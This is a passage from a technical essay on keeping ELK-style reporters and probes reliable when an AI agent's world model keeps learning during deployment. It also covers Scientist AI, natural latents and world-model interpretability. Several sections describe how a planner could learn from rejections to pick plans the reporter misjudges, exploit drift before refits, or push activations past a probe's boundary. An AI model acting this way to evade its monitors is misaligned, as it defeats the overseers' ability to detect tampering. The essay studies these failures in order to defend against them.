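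| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze the world model | The agent stops learning | None | None | Prevents all of them, except learning inside a single prediction |
| Freeze only the reporter | None | None | None | New facts and small changes of code |
| Retrain the reporter at intervals | None, or a pause at each refit | Old labels for a new code, new labels for new concepts | Up to one interval | Changes that are slow compared with the interval |
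| Train both together | Some, if the reporter's loss also alters the world model | The same, but continuously | Very little | Gradual changes |
| Align new latent states to old ones | None | None, only unlabelled clips | Short | Changes of code that keep the overall structure |

Freezing the world model is the safest option for the reporter, but it harms the agent's performance the most. Real environments keep producing situations that the training data didn't cover, and an agent with a frozen world model keeps making the same mistakes in them.

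One compromise is to keep the working agent's world model fixed for a week while a copy trains on that week's data. Overseers then fit a reporter to the copy, check it, and deploy both. The working agent's world model is always a week or so out of date, which may be too slow for a firm whose competitors update theirs continuously, but overseers regain the pause assumed in ARC's footnote about rounds of training.

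In this arrangement, the planner has to use the fixed version of the world model too. If it used the newest version while the reporter read an older one, the planner could find a form of tampering that the older model doesn't represent. The reporter would then give the wrong answer despite translating the older model faithfully.

Freezing only the reporter takes the least work. According to Tsatsos, freezing a probe avoids having to collect labelled prompts again, extract the new model's activations and refit the probe. His frozen probes lost little accuracy, but the models' training did not reward them for evading the probes.

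*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training language models to produce activations that a probe would classify as harmless. With the probe frozen, its loss fell to zero, but the models still scored above 0.40 on a measure of harmful compliance for which lower is better. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary without much change in behaviour. A frozen reporter may therefore survive ordinary drift but still fail quickly if training rewards the agent for evading it.

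The same experiments show that probes can be refitted without new labels. The experimenters first trained the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. To refit them, they ran the same examples through the current model and trained on the new activations. The vault's overseers could do this with old clips, because a change in how the model encodes "the diamond is gone" doesn't change whether the diamond was gone in a given clip. They would need new labels only for new situations, or for a concept that has split.

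How often the reporter needs refitting depends on how fast the code moves. If the code turned by about 1° a day, as in the mouse olfactory cortex, a weekly refit would leave the reporter at most 7° out of date. In the diamond example, a 7° error lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A concept can split much faster, perhaps after a single surprising event.

Overseers could also refit the reporter when something signals a change. *Before We Adapt* (2026) suggests that a world model's prediction errors may show when the context has changed and old knowledge is no longer enough. It divides continual learning into reusing knowledge, adapting it and acquiring new knowledge. The same division might apply to reporters, with no refit when the agent reuses knowledge, a refit on old labels when it adapts knowledge, and a refit with new labels when it acquires new knowledge.

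Prediction errors would not reveal every important change, however. A pure rotation of the latent space, for example, leaves every prediction the same. Overseers could catch it by running a fixed set of reference clips through the current world model every day and comparing the reporter's answers with its original ones. This check needs no new labels, but it would miss a variable whose meaning has changed only in cases of tampering, unless the reference set includes such cases.

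Training the reporter and the world model together keeps the reporter from lagging far behind. In the probe experiments, updating the probe for several steps after each change to the model worked far better than freezing the probe. But if the reporter's loss can also alter the world model, gradient descent can lower that loss by making the labeller's opinion easier to read, which helps the human simulator. For a similar reason, Christiano and colleagues don't want a reporter to learn quickly by sharing parameters with the world model. Overseers can stop the reporter's loss from altering the world model while still updating the reporter as the world model changes.

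Aligning two models' representations requires no labels. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* used 600 ordinary sentences to fit a rotation between pairs of language models, then used the rotation to move probes from one model to the other. For properties of the text, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the new model. For judging whether statements were true, they kept 86%, and less when compared with a stronger kind of probe. They did worse at predicting whether the model would change its answer to please a user, partly because the two models did so on different prompts. The paired models came from different families, so successive versions of one agent should be easier to align.

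Even so, on four tasks, the best probes trained directly in the new model needed only 4 to 57 labelled examples to match the moved probes. The paper therefore recommends retraining whenever the original labelled texts are still available. Overseers who have kept an agent's old labelled clips would use alignment mainly as a stopgap until they can retrain the probes.

Repeated alignment adds another risk. When the researchers moved probes through an intermediate model, the median result on each task was at least 96% of what a direct move achieved, but the worst was 47%. Overseers can avoid long chains by saving the original world model and aligning each new version to it directly, which users of brain implants can't do. But as new versions differ more from the original, there may be less shared structure to match.

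### The penalty on working with many world models

ARC's penalty on reporters that work with many world models is in the most direct conflict with deployment learning. Christiano and colleagues give it in pseudocode. Let C(θ, R) measure how implausible the answers of reporter R look to a person when R reads world model θ, and let

L(θ) = C(θ, R) + ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖², the sum of the squared weights, stands for the world model's complexity. With θ_R for the reporter's own weights, the penalty is

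penalty = L(θ) − min L(θ′) + ‖θ_R‖²,

where the minimum covers alternative world models θ′. The penalty is large if R would give equally plausible answers when reading a much simpler world model. A direct translator should do well, because it makes sense only with a world model that has the right variables in the right places.

The direct translator's dependence on detail also makes it break when learning moves the variables, whereas a human simulator with access to the current footage keeps working. So the dependence that the penalty rewards while θ is fixed becomes a weakness once θ starts to change.

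The size of the conflict depends on how predictable the changes are. In ARC's simpler description, the penalty is the logarithm of the number of world models that a reporter works with. If an agent's world model is updated weekly, a reporter that worked with exactly the 52 versions from one year would have a penalty of only log₂ 52, or 5.7 bits. But nobody knows those versions in advance. If each update depends on b bits of experience that the trainers can't predict, there may be 2ⁿᵇ possible versions after n weeks, and a reporter that works with all of them would have a penalty of nb bits.

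The human simulator works with every world model that represents footage in the same way. If the footage format leaves F bits of the world model open, the simulator's penalty is F bits. Other things being equal, the penalty favours a translator built to last n weeks only if nb is less than F, where b is the number of unpredictable bits the agent learns each week. If F is a billion bits, the translator could be built to last up to about 19 years when the agent learns a million bits a week, but only ten weeks when it learns a hundred million. Such a translator would also be very hard to build, because it would have to find the diamond in world models that don't exist yet.

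If overseers refit the reporter after every update to the world model, it has to work only with the current θ, and the penalty can keep favouring reporters that depend on θ's details. This removes the conflict as long as each update is small enough that the old reporter still works until the refit is done.

Refitting also brings back the memorising reporter, which simulates a human as long as the world model matches its stored copy and otherwise gives nonsense. Each refit updates the copy, so the reporter can keep simulating a human. Without refits, changes to the world model would soon expose it. Tsatsos cites a finding that reinforcement learning changes only about 5% to 30% of a language model's parameters. Even at 5%, if the reporter checks one random parameter per answer, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the next hundred answers would be nonsense.

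Overseers could use this by testing each old reporter on the new world model before refitting the reporter. On clips with known answers, a memorising reporter would start to give nonsense, a direct translator would probably get slightly worse, and a human simulator that reads the footage would not get worse. A reporter that stays perfectly accurate while the world model changes would therefore be suspicious. The test could only give a hint, because some variables hardly drift and some human simulators depend on variables that do. If overseers also trained reporters to pass the test, a human simulator could learn to make a few mistakes after each update.

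Christiano and colleagues also point out that a reporter could lower its penalty by making the search for a simpler world model too hard to complete. They suggest that a real algorithm would have to measure how much the reporter compresses each step of gradient descent, rather than the finished world model. Learning during deployment consists of such steps, so this version might suit a learning agent better than a fixed one. They make this suggestion in a footnote and don't give an algorithm.

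Two entrants for the 2022 prize wanted to extend the penalty to any reporter that could easily be adapted to work with many world models. The Alignment Research Center objected that a human simulator could be so scrambled that adapting it would be as hard as starting again. If an agent keeps learning, the extension might also penalise some of the reporters that overseers want, which are easy to adapt to the next version of the world model.

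### Complexity, speed and downstream variables

A complexity penalty that favours the direct translator at first can later favour the human simulator, because the agent's world model may grow until translating its variables takes more bits than simulating a person. Suppose the human simulator is 10,000 bits long, while the direct translator starts at 6,000 bits and grows by 100 bits a week. The penalty favours the direct translator for the first 40 weeks. After that, it favours the human simulator if the reporter is refitted from scratch. Ordinary clips would not reveal the switch, because both reporters answer them correctly.

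Penalising only the change from last week's reporter would avoid this. Extending the direct translator in week 41 takes 100 bits, far fewer than writing a human simulator. Several people proposed such a sequence of reporters for the 2022 prize, and it is the closest thing in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work to refitting after every update. ARC's counterexample was a world model that acquires a second way of predicting, for which a new human simulator may be shorter than a new translator.

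That seems more likely in an agent that learns for years than in one that trains once. The honest part of the reporter could also become irrelevant even if it stays the same. Suppose the new way of predicting contributes 5% of each prediction at first and 95% two years later. The reporter would still contain an honest translation of the old way of predicting, but its answers would come mostly from the human simulator.

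ARC considered one possible solution. The world model might need its own translator between the two ways of predicting, for example to turn gliders into cells when a prediction needs more detail, and a reporter could then use that translator. But ARC thought the world model might improve faster if it used the same bits for the new way of predicting instead, until that way replaced the old one.

Whether a penalty on computation time favors the direct translator depends on which inferences the world model has already made. As the agent learns more, it solves problems that a human simulator would have to work through from the footage, which helps the direct translator. But the world model can also learn shortcuts. After a thousand uneventful nights, it might predict an unchanged picture without first working out where the diamond is, and the direct translator would then have to work that out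 itself. We would need experiments to find out which effect is stronger.

The penalty on downstream variables makes the reporter recalculate whatever it needs from random noise. If the reporter does this with its own weights, it contains a partial copy of the world model, which becomes more out of date with every update to the world model. Giving the reporter access to the current world model's calculations would fix that. However, learning can also change the order in which the world model calculates things. A world model trained on data about thousands of viewers might calculate early on what a viewer will believe, and a reporter that stops as soon as it has an answer would then stop at the viewer's belief more often.

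### Consistency checks and ensembles

ARC's consistency check looks for suspicious correlations in a reporter's answers to many inputs. If those answers come from different versions of the world model, an honest reporter can produce the same correlations.

Take the earlier example, where X is an innocent-looking feature of the vault's actions that helps with tampering. Suppose engineers then fix the camera while the agent learns to turn X into a good defence. Tampering and defence are independent in both versions of the world model, and the direct translator reports this correctly. Overseers who pool equal numbers of answers from the two versions would see this:

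| Direct translator, given X | Old version | New version | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering | 49% | 1% | 25% |
| Successful defence | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |

The human simulator in the original example reported 25% for each event, with a correlation of −0.32. The check would penalise the honest reporter for a correlation that comes entirely from the pooling.

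Overseers can avoid this by saving a version of the world model and asking all their questions about that version. They would also have to recalculate which sign of correlation to penalise. For a human simulator, the sign depends on whether the world model assigns a safe-looking diamond a higher or lower probability than a person does, and learning can reverse which probability is higher. If the camera's weakness is gone and the agent has found no new defence, the world model's probability could fall below the person's. The human simulator's correlation would then become positive, and a penalty on negative correlations would no longer affect it.

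Ensembles are prone to false alarms. If drift raised the false-alarm rate of each of the twenty reporters in the earlier example from 1% to 3%, the ensemble would block about 46% of harmless plans, up from about 18%.

The obvious repair is to reset each reporter's threshold. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* found that thresholds have to come from harmless examples of the kind the probe will meet in use, because harmless prompts from another source led to more false alarms. For the vault, those examples would be recent plans known to be harmless. If overseers only assumed that recent plans were harmless, and some had involved successful tampering, they would teach the ensemble to ignore such tampering.

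Retiring the reporters that raise the most false alarms would be worse. Drift affects the reporters that read the latent state closely, so the direct translators are likely to become the noisiest members. Human simulators that read the current footage would not raise these false alarms. Overseers who removed a noisy reporter every month could end up with an ensemble that never raises a false alarm and never detects hidden tampering. Refitting the noisy reporters and checking whether the alarms persist would be better.

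Overseers might also benefit from combining reporters from several saved versions of one agent. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* averaged probes that had been transferred from several different models. On tasks where transferred probes did worse than newly trained ones, averaging closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap. Nobody has shown that combining reporters would help with tampering.

### How many labels a year of refits needs

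Suppose that each refit uses 10,000 new labels, the figure that Christiano and colleagues use as an example, and that labellers make one error per million, independently of one another. The chance that a single refit contains no errors is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 99%.

For 52 weekly refits it is e^(−0.52), or about 59%.

| Schedule for one year | Labels | Chance of no errors at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
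| Train once | 10,000 | 99% |
| Refit monthly with new labels | 120,000 | 89% |
| Refit weekly with new labels | 520,000 | 59% |
| Refit daily with new labels | 3,650,000 | 3% |
| Refit weekly with the same labels | 10,000 | 99% |

To have a 99% chance of an error-free year with weekly refits, labellers could make only about one error per 52 million labels. At one minute per label, the year's 520,000 labels would take almost 8,700 hours, and nobody achieves an error rate of even one in a million at that pace.

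A single error matters this much only if the two reporters are otherwise tied. If a penalty favours the direct translator strongly enough to outweigh one bad label per refit, the chance that all 52 refits succeed rises from 59% to 99.7%. That is a good reason to keep looking for penalties, even if none works in every case. Christiano and colleagues also think much lower error rates are achievable, perhaps one in a billion with enough care.

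Reusing labels avoids most of the burden, but old clips don't cover new situations. A mixed schedule could keep the original 10,000 labels and add 200 a week. After a year the pool would contain 20,400 labels, with a 98% chance of no errors. Any error would affect every later refit until someone found it. To find such errors, Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the few clips that most influence how a reporter answers confusing cases, then relabelling or discarding them.

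The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of this calculation. If a new kind of tampering fools one careful labeller, it will probably fool the others, so their labels for such clips will all be wrong. Learning during deployment makes new kinds of tampering more likely, so the error rate would tend to rise during the year.

### When the agent's choices shape the data

An agent that learns from its own actions chooses much of its training data. In the loop from *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, only the results of actions the planner picked enter the totals. A reporter that can reject plans therefore affects what the world model learns and which clips are available for the next refit.

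For example, suppose the reporter wrongly flags every plan that uses the vault's trapdoor. The planner stops using the trapdoor, so no new clips show that it was harmless, and refitting on recent clips can't correct the mistake. Plans that the reporter wrongly approves are carried out and do appear in the data, but if the tampering succeeds, labellers will mark those clips as safe. Overseers could collect the missing clips by trying some rejected plans in a replica of the vault with a worthless stone on the pedestal.

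The agent may also learn about the reporter. Christiano and colleagues would hide some of the reporters' training data from the world model, but this secrecy would be hard to maintain during deployment because every rejected plan reveals information about the evaluators. A world model that had seen thousands of rejections could predict the next one. The planner could then search for plans it expects the reporter to approve, including plans that exploit drift just before a refit.

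A planner that has to satisfy the reporter will tend to select plans about which the reporter is wrong, even if the agent doesn't learn during deployment. If it does learn, it can also reuse what worked last time. Refitting the reporter at unpredictable times would make this harder, as would reserving some reporters for occasional audits whose results never reach the agent.

The best experimental evidence here is mildly encouraging. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained models against continuously updated probes. Afterwards, new probes could still detect dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 and harmfulness with 0.85 to 0.90, about as well as before, so the training had not hidden the information. The models also behaved better, with one improving from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on a test of honesty under pressure, with no loss of general ability.

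However, people had already labelled the examples in these experiments correctly, so the results don't show what would happen with tampering that fools the labellers. The training also had an odd effect on one model's response to a harmful request. Asked for instructions for making a bomb, it described a "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. That is harmless in a chatbot, but if the same kind of pressure led a world model to represent a theft as something innocent, the reporter would translate the innocent version. Having to predict footage would discourage the world model from doing this, but only where the theft and the innocent version would look different in the footage.

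### Labels from hindsight

Deployment also gives people time to discover that their labels were wrong, which a single round of training can't. For example, ARC's robber hides the theft with a fake screen, which rips long afterwards. Labellers who had marked the original clip as safe can then correct the label. They now have a clip that looks fine to any viewer, paired with the true answer, which is what ARC was looking for when it tried to improve the labels. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer gets this clip wrong.

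When preparing such clips, overseers should compute the latent state from the original clip alone, since otherwise the reporter could learn to answer from the footage of the rip. They should also use a version of the world model whose latent state represents the trick. If the latent state misses the trick, the corrected label penalises the direct translator for reporting that state accurately.

The corrected labels are also only part of the picture. Suppose that 1,000 clips show tampering that fooled the labellers, and that 300 of these cases come to light within a year. One more reporter now has to be considered, which predicts what people will believe after a year of further footage. It can be called the hindsight simulator. If the world model understood all 1,000 cases, the errors counted in training are:

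| Reporter | 300 corrected clips | 700 uncorrected clips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translator | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Human simulator | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Hindsight simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct translator ranks last because the other 700 labels are still wrong. Overseers don't know which 700 these are, so to remove them they would have to leave out every "safe" label that nobody has independently confirmed. The direct translator would then have no errors, while the ordinary human simulator would get the corrected clips wrong. But the hindsight simulator would have no errors either, so the labels would again fail to separate the direct translator from a simulator.

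The Alignment Research Center raised the same objection to prize entries that proposed training a reporter on the judgements of better and better evaluators, in the hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to simulate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the training data. If that evaluator would also miss some kinds of tampering, so would the reporter. Labelling each judgement with the quality of its evaluator doesn't help much, because the reporter may learn how evaluators at each level reach their judgements.

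Still, the hindsight simulator may be harder to learn than the ordinary one, because it has to take a fake screen into account to predict whether the screen will ever rip. Corrected clips are therefore a natural source of questions for a penalty on computation time, which requires questions that are hard to answer from the footage but that the world model has already solved. Using the clips and the penalty together might work better than using either alone.

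Corrected clips would become rarer as the agent improved. A planner that looks far enough ahead to predict the footage of a ripped screen will count it against the plan, so it will prefer tampering that nobody ever discovers. The corrected labels would then come mostly from the agent's early, clumsy attempts.

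## Designs that constrain the world model's concepts

The methods so far let the world model learn whatever concepts predict best, then try to read them. If designers could control which concepts it uses, or rely on it to use familiar ones, they might not need a trained reporter, or could at least keep one up to date more easily.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI that makes predictions but has no goals. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to develop a safer alternative to today's leading models that could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

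In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares this "Scientist AI" to the laws of physics. A very good simulator of physics would predict what happens to people without preferring any outcome. He argues that current models pick up goals nobody chose, partly by imitating people's writing and partly through reinforcement learning.

The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), couples a world model to a network that answers questions. The network approximates an average over all theories, weighted by how probable the data make each one:

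P(answer | question, data) = Σ_T P(answer | question, T) · P(T | data).

Suppose two theories about the vault fit the data. The first has probability 70% and says that the camera feed is live, in which case the diamond is in the room with probability 99%. The second has probability 30% and says that the feed is a recording, in which case the diamond is in the room with probability 10%. The answer to "is the diamond in the room?" is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 72%.

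Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give every variable a sentence as its name, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Each variable is either true or false. A network called the Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability of y. Its training goes roughly like this:

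1. A preprocessing program rewrites the data as statements that are certainly true. It records measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, so a guard's note that the diamond is safe becomes "the guard wrote that the diamond was safe".
2. A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain the record. "The diamond was safe" has to be one of them. Another might be "the guard took a bribe".
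3. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts it so that they help account for the data.

People can then ask either whether something is true or whether an observer would say it is. In the example, "the diamond is in the room" gets 72%, while "a guard watching the feed would say the diamond is in the room" might get 98%. A direct translator would give the first answer and a human simulator would give the second, so the hope is that users can choose between them by how they word the question.

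The separation from agency comes from a rule about training. A published price forecast can move the price, so a Predictor rewarded for forecasts that later came true might learn to make forecasts that fulfil themselves. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing a prediction. The Predictor may still predict those consequences. Ordinary code around it looks for a value q that satisfies

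q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

which means that the forecast still holds once people have reacted to it. If several values qualify, the code chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

### Why Bengio settles for less than ELK

Bengio treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown", and argues that with enough data and compute its confident answers become trustworthy. He doesn't claim to solve ELK, and the Predictor might still answer "unknown" when it has latent knowledge of the answer. A guardrail can tolerate this because it blocks every plan that it can't confidently classify as safe. Future harm is rarely certain, so the guardrail uses statements about probabilities, such as "the probability of theft is below 1%", which are either true or false given the data.

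Bengio and colleagues prove a version of this. They show that certain failures become vanishingly rare among the queries made in deployment, such as the Predictor giving a statement a probability above 95% when the ideal probability, given the data, is below 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the ideal probabilities on those queries, which is most of what a sceptic would want proved. This assumption is harder to satisfy when a planner searches for plans the guardrail will approve. They leave adversarial queries for future work.

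It also concedes that the network may have beliefs it can't express as statements. Its case for safety in spite of this is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors with a similar training loss made any given error, and the errors were independent, a share of only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, and it has the form

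P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. Nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

A human simulator shows why independence matters, since all its errors have the same cause. A Predictor that treated "X is true" as "well-informed people would conclude X" would approve every plan that fools well-informed people. If 1% of Predictors had this confusion, about 1% would make all 10,000 errors, even without a hidden goal.

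The design therefore depends on factual sentences keeping their ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues expect them to, because a single fact about a chemical compound can explain measurements, papers and translations, whereas a theory about what people say has to explain each of these separately. They label this an assumption and suggest testing it, for example by asking matched questions about the fact and about what people say. The argument is good when plenty of independent evidence bears on a fact, but weakest when tampering succeeds, because all the records may then contain the same falsehood. Tampering with a camera also puts a falsehood among the facts if the preprocessing records "the diamond was on the pedestal" instead of "the camera showed a diamond".

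When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He has arguments that it shouldn't, but he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking the meanings against those of an ordinary language model. This would probably catch a variable whose meaning had become bizarre, but it might miss one whose meaning had shifted from what is true to what people believe, because language models learn from what people write.

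A brain-like AGI could not be a Scientist AI, because it learns from rewards and from the results of its own actions, whereas the Predictor doesn't learn during deployment. What happens after the Predictor's release can only enter the dataset for a later training run. The Predictor could still serve as a guardrail for a brain-like agent, and since it wouldn't read the agent's latent state, changes in the agent's code wouldn't affect it. But it would have only its own knowledge to rely on. If the agent discovered a new way to corrupt a camera after the Predictor was trained, it would know something the Predictor doesn't, and safety would depend on the Predictor being uncertain enough to block the plan. The longer the gap between training runs, the more often this would happen.

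### Natural latents

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks a world model may learn familiar concepts even if its design doesn't force it to. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds learning about the same environment converge on many of the same concepts, because the environment largely determines which summaries are useful. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Separately trained neural networks also tend to develop similar representations.

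Their paper asks when one agent can be certain of translating a concept into another agent's terms. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither part gives any more information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is small. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

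The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, both of which satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

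The proof begins with mediation, which requires Bob's latent to account for any information that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice can work out her latent from either part alone, so it consists of shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob may use X₁ or X₂ itself, so Alice's latent must be a function of each part separately, which is the redundancy condition.

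The result also holds approximately. If Bob's latent falls short of the mediation condition by ε_med bits and Alice's falls short of the redundancy condition by ε_red bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one worked example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing.

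If "the diamond is in the room" were a natural latent, any world model that met the conditions would contain it. That would rule out some of ARC's worst cases, in which the best model has nothing that corresponds to "diamond". But the theorem only guarantees that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell call finding it hard work. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observables.

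The theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions, which is a serious limitation for ELK. ELK matters most when the world model predicts tampering that a person doesn't, and in those cases their predictions about the footage differ.

Concepts that satisfy the theorem's conditions only approximately are also a problem. Suppose the vault has two cameras, anyone who loops one feed also loops the other, and one in a thousand clips that show a diamond is a fake. "Both feeds show a diamond" is then an exact natural latent over the two feeds, and "the diamond is in the room" misses the conditions by only about a hundredth of a bit, because fakes are rare. Each concept is nearly a function of the other, yet they disagree in every case of hidden tampering. The theorem bounds only the average error, which is small for a human simulator because such cases are rare.

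For a world model that keeps learning, an earlier version can be Alice and a later version Bob. Wentworth and Lorell similarly apply their result to scientific theories, to ask which concepts will carry over into future ones. A natural latent can be encoded differently or split into finer variables, but it can't disappear as long as the new version makes the same predictions about the two observables and its latents still explain how they are related. Overseers would still have to refit the reporter, but they could be sure the latent was still there to find.

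But learning changes predictions, so the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the agent already predicted as well as it ever will. It probably covers where ordinary diamonds sit in ordinary rooms, but it does not cover new ways to fool a camera. In a brain-like agent, the theorem would apply to the whole world model, whereas a thought assessor reads only the current thought.

### Byrnes's doubts and Wentworth's replies

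Byrnes thinks that probably no one could prove what the variables in an AGI's world model mean, partly because the model keeps changing as the AGI learns. He discussed a strategy, which he took to be Wentworth's plan, that starts by precisely defining objects in three-dimensional space and then translates the AGI's understanding into those terms. He was sceptical of it because "honesty", "solar cell efficiency" and "daytime" are hard to describe in terms of localised objects.

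Wentworth replied in the comments that his abstractions, such as daytime, don't have to be localised. Light measured outside a house predicts light measured outside an office across town, and "daytime" is the information that all such measurements share. This deals with Byrnes's objection about location. Honesty looks harder to capture this way, since a careful liar and an honest person can leave the same traces.

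Wentworth expects concepts that the AI has and people lack to be the same kind of thing as human concepts. Someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow but could understand it after seeing some. He concludes that it should be straightforward, at least conceptually, to model how people would reason about or value a new concept.

Byrnes answered with the example of ems, minds copied from human brains and run on computers. Someone who had never heard of ems and had to decide whether to care about them would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice which thoughts set off their own innate reactions. Byrnes thinks an AGI with human-like innate drives could do the same, but that anyone able to build one would arguably have solved the safety problem already.

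Wentworth wants the AGI to model the process that generates a person's values, but not to reason like a person about everything else. In his example, an inventor designs a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. An AI that can design such machines needs an equally superhuman ability to notice dangers like this. Byrnes doubts that generating values can be separated from other reasoning, because deciding what to care about uses the same mental activities as making sense of any confusing topic. A model of a person's values would then be a complete human-like AGI inside another AI. If the inner AGI never wanted anything bad, the outer AI would be redundant, and if it did, the outer AI might not notice. Wentworth said he weakly expected that the part of human reasoning that generates values can be separated from the rest.

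Their disagreement about values matters a great deal for deciding what an AGI should want but less for ARC's narrow questions, since a reporter's answer about whether the diamond is gone doesn't depend on how people would feel about ems.

Byrnes also sketched a strategy of matching the AGI's world model to a reference model that people can read, such as Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge. He expects a fuzzy match at best, with parts of each model missing from the other. But computers can learn to translate between languages without any paired texts, which he takes as a hint that two models with similar internal structure probably describe the same things. Overseers could repeat the matching as the agent learned, much as they could realign latent states, though no one could prove much from it.

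### The ontological lock

Another participant in that discussion proposed an "ontological lock", which would force the AI to use a particular ontology, such as objects in three-dimensional space. Programmers could then write code that looks things up in the world model directly, for example by checking coordinates to see whether the diamond is in the room. No interface would have to be trained, so there would be no risk of one that worked in training but failed on new cases.

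The commenter argued that a lock also keeps things separate from pictures of them. An AI that learned "happiness" from examples might associate it with photographs of happy people and fill the world with those. In a three-dimensional ontology, a photograph is a flat object, not a person. Some abstract concepts could be defined too. For example, a program could define solar cell efficiency by calculating how much power the modeled panel would produce under standard sunlight.

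The lock does not work for concepts that nobody can define this way. The commenter admitted that people might be unable to define honesty precisely, and that the AI would probably not count ems (emulated human minds) as people unless someone programmed it to.

Even if designers fix the format of the variables, Christiano and colleagues warned, a model might keep a variable but change what it stands for. Designers could prevent this by also fixing the rules that turn a three-dimensional scene into a camera image. But if those rules assume that cameras work, the model can explain looped footage of a diamond only by placing a diamond on the pedestal. The lookup would then return the wrong answer because the world model itself would be wrong. To avoid this, the designers would have to include every way a camera can fail or be fooled, which is the knowledge they hoped to get from the AI.

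A complete lock would keep the agent's concepts from drifting, splitting or disappearing during deployment learning, while still letting it learn new facts. The online planner described earlier, whose encoder stays fixed while the rest of its world model learns, is a mild version. A complete lock would limit a brain-like AGI much more, because learning new concepts is a large part of what would make it capable. Its designers would be tempted to lock some variables and let others develop freely. Training would then tend to put whatever the locked variables can't express into the free ones, and overseers would need a reporter for the free variables.

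### Reading the whole world model

Thane Ruthenis relies on the world model's own structure instead of imposing one. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he argues that people who could read and edit an AGI's world model could align it even if its plans and values stayed opaque. He thinks this would solve ELK. Engineers might also keep the world model, discard the rest of the AGI, and train a new planner to pursue a goal defined in the model's concepts. He acknowledges that the world model would stop growing without its agent, but he expects someone could program it to improve.

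He thinks people could learn to read the world model because many parts of an AGI have to use it. The planner might need any fact, since even the weather on Mars could matter to a plan for deceiving someone. So every concept should be stored in a consistent format that the other parts can read. Anyone who worked out the format could read the entire model without deciphering each concept separately.

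Ruthenis applies this to learning during use. An advanced AGI would need to add, remove and merge concepts as it ran, and the same planner would have to read both old and new knowledge. He therefore expects the format to stay much the same, at least until the AGI begins to redesign itself. If he is right, overseers could decode the format once and keep using the result on a brain-like agent that learned for years.

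In the mouse experiments, the mice kept reacting to an odour in the same way while the brain's code for it drifted, perhaps because whatever reads that code keeps adjusting to it. This is evidence that the parts of an agent can stay compatible without a stable format, in which case a reporter would have to keep adjusting too.

Language models may not have a unified world model either. Ruthenis describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's text about the tower then described it as being in Rome, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. He suspects that either a unified model exists but researchers haven't found it yet, or one will form only in more capable systems.

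One commenter objected that a world model can divide up the same world in many ways, so several possible concepts might roughly match a single human one. Training would influence which of them the model developed, so people would have to shape how the AI learns as well as interpret the world model it learns. Ruthenis replied that this would mean the natural abstraction hypothesis had failed, and that his argument assumes it holds.

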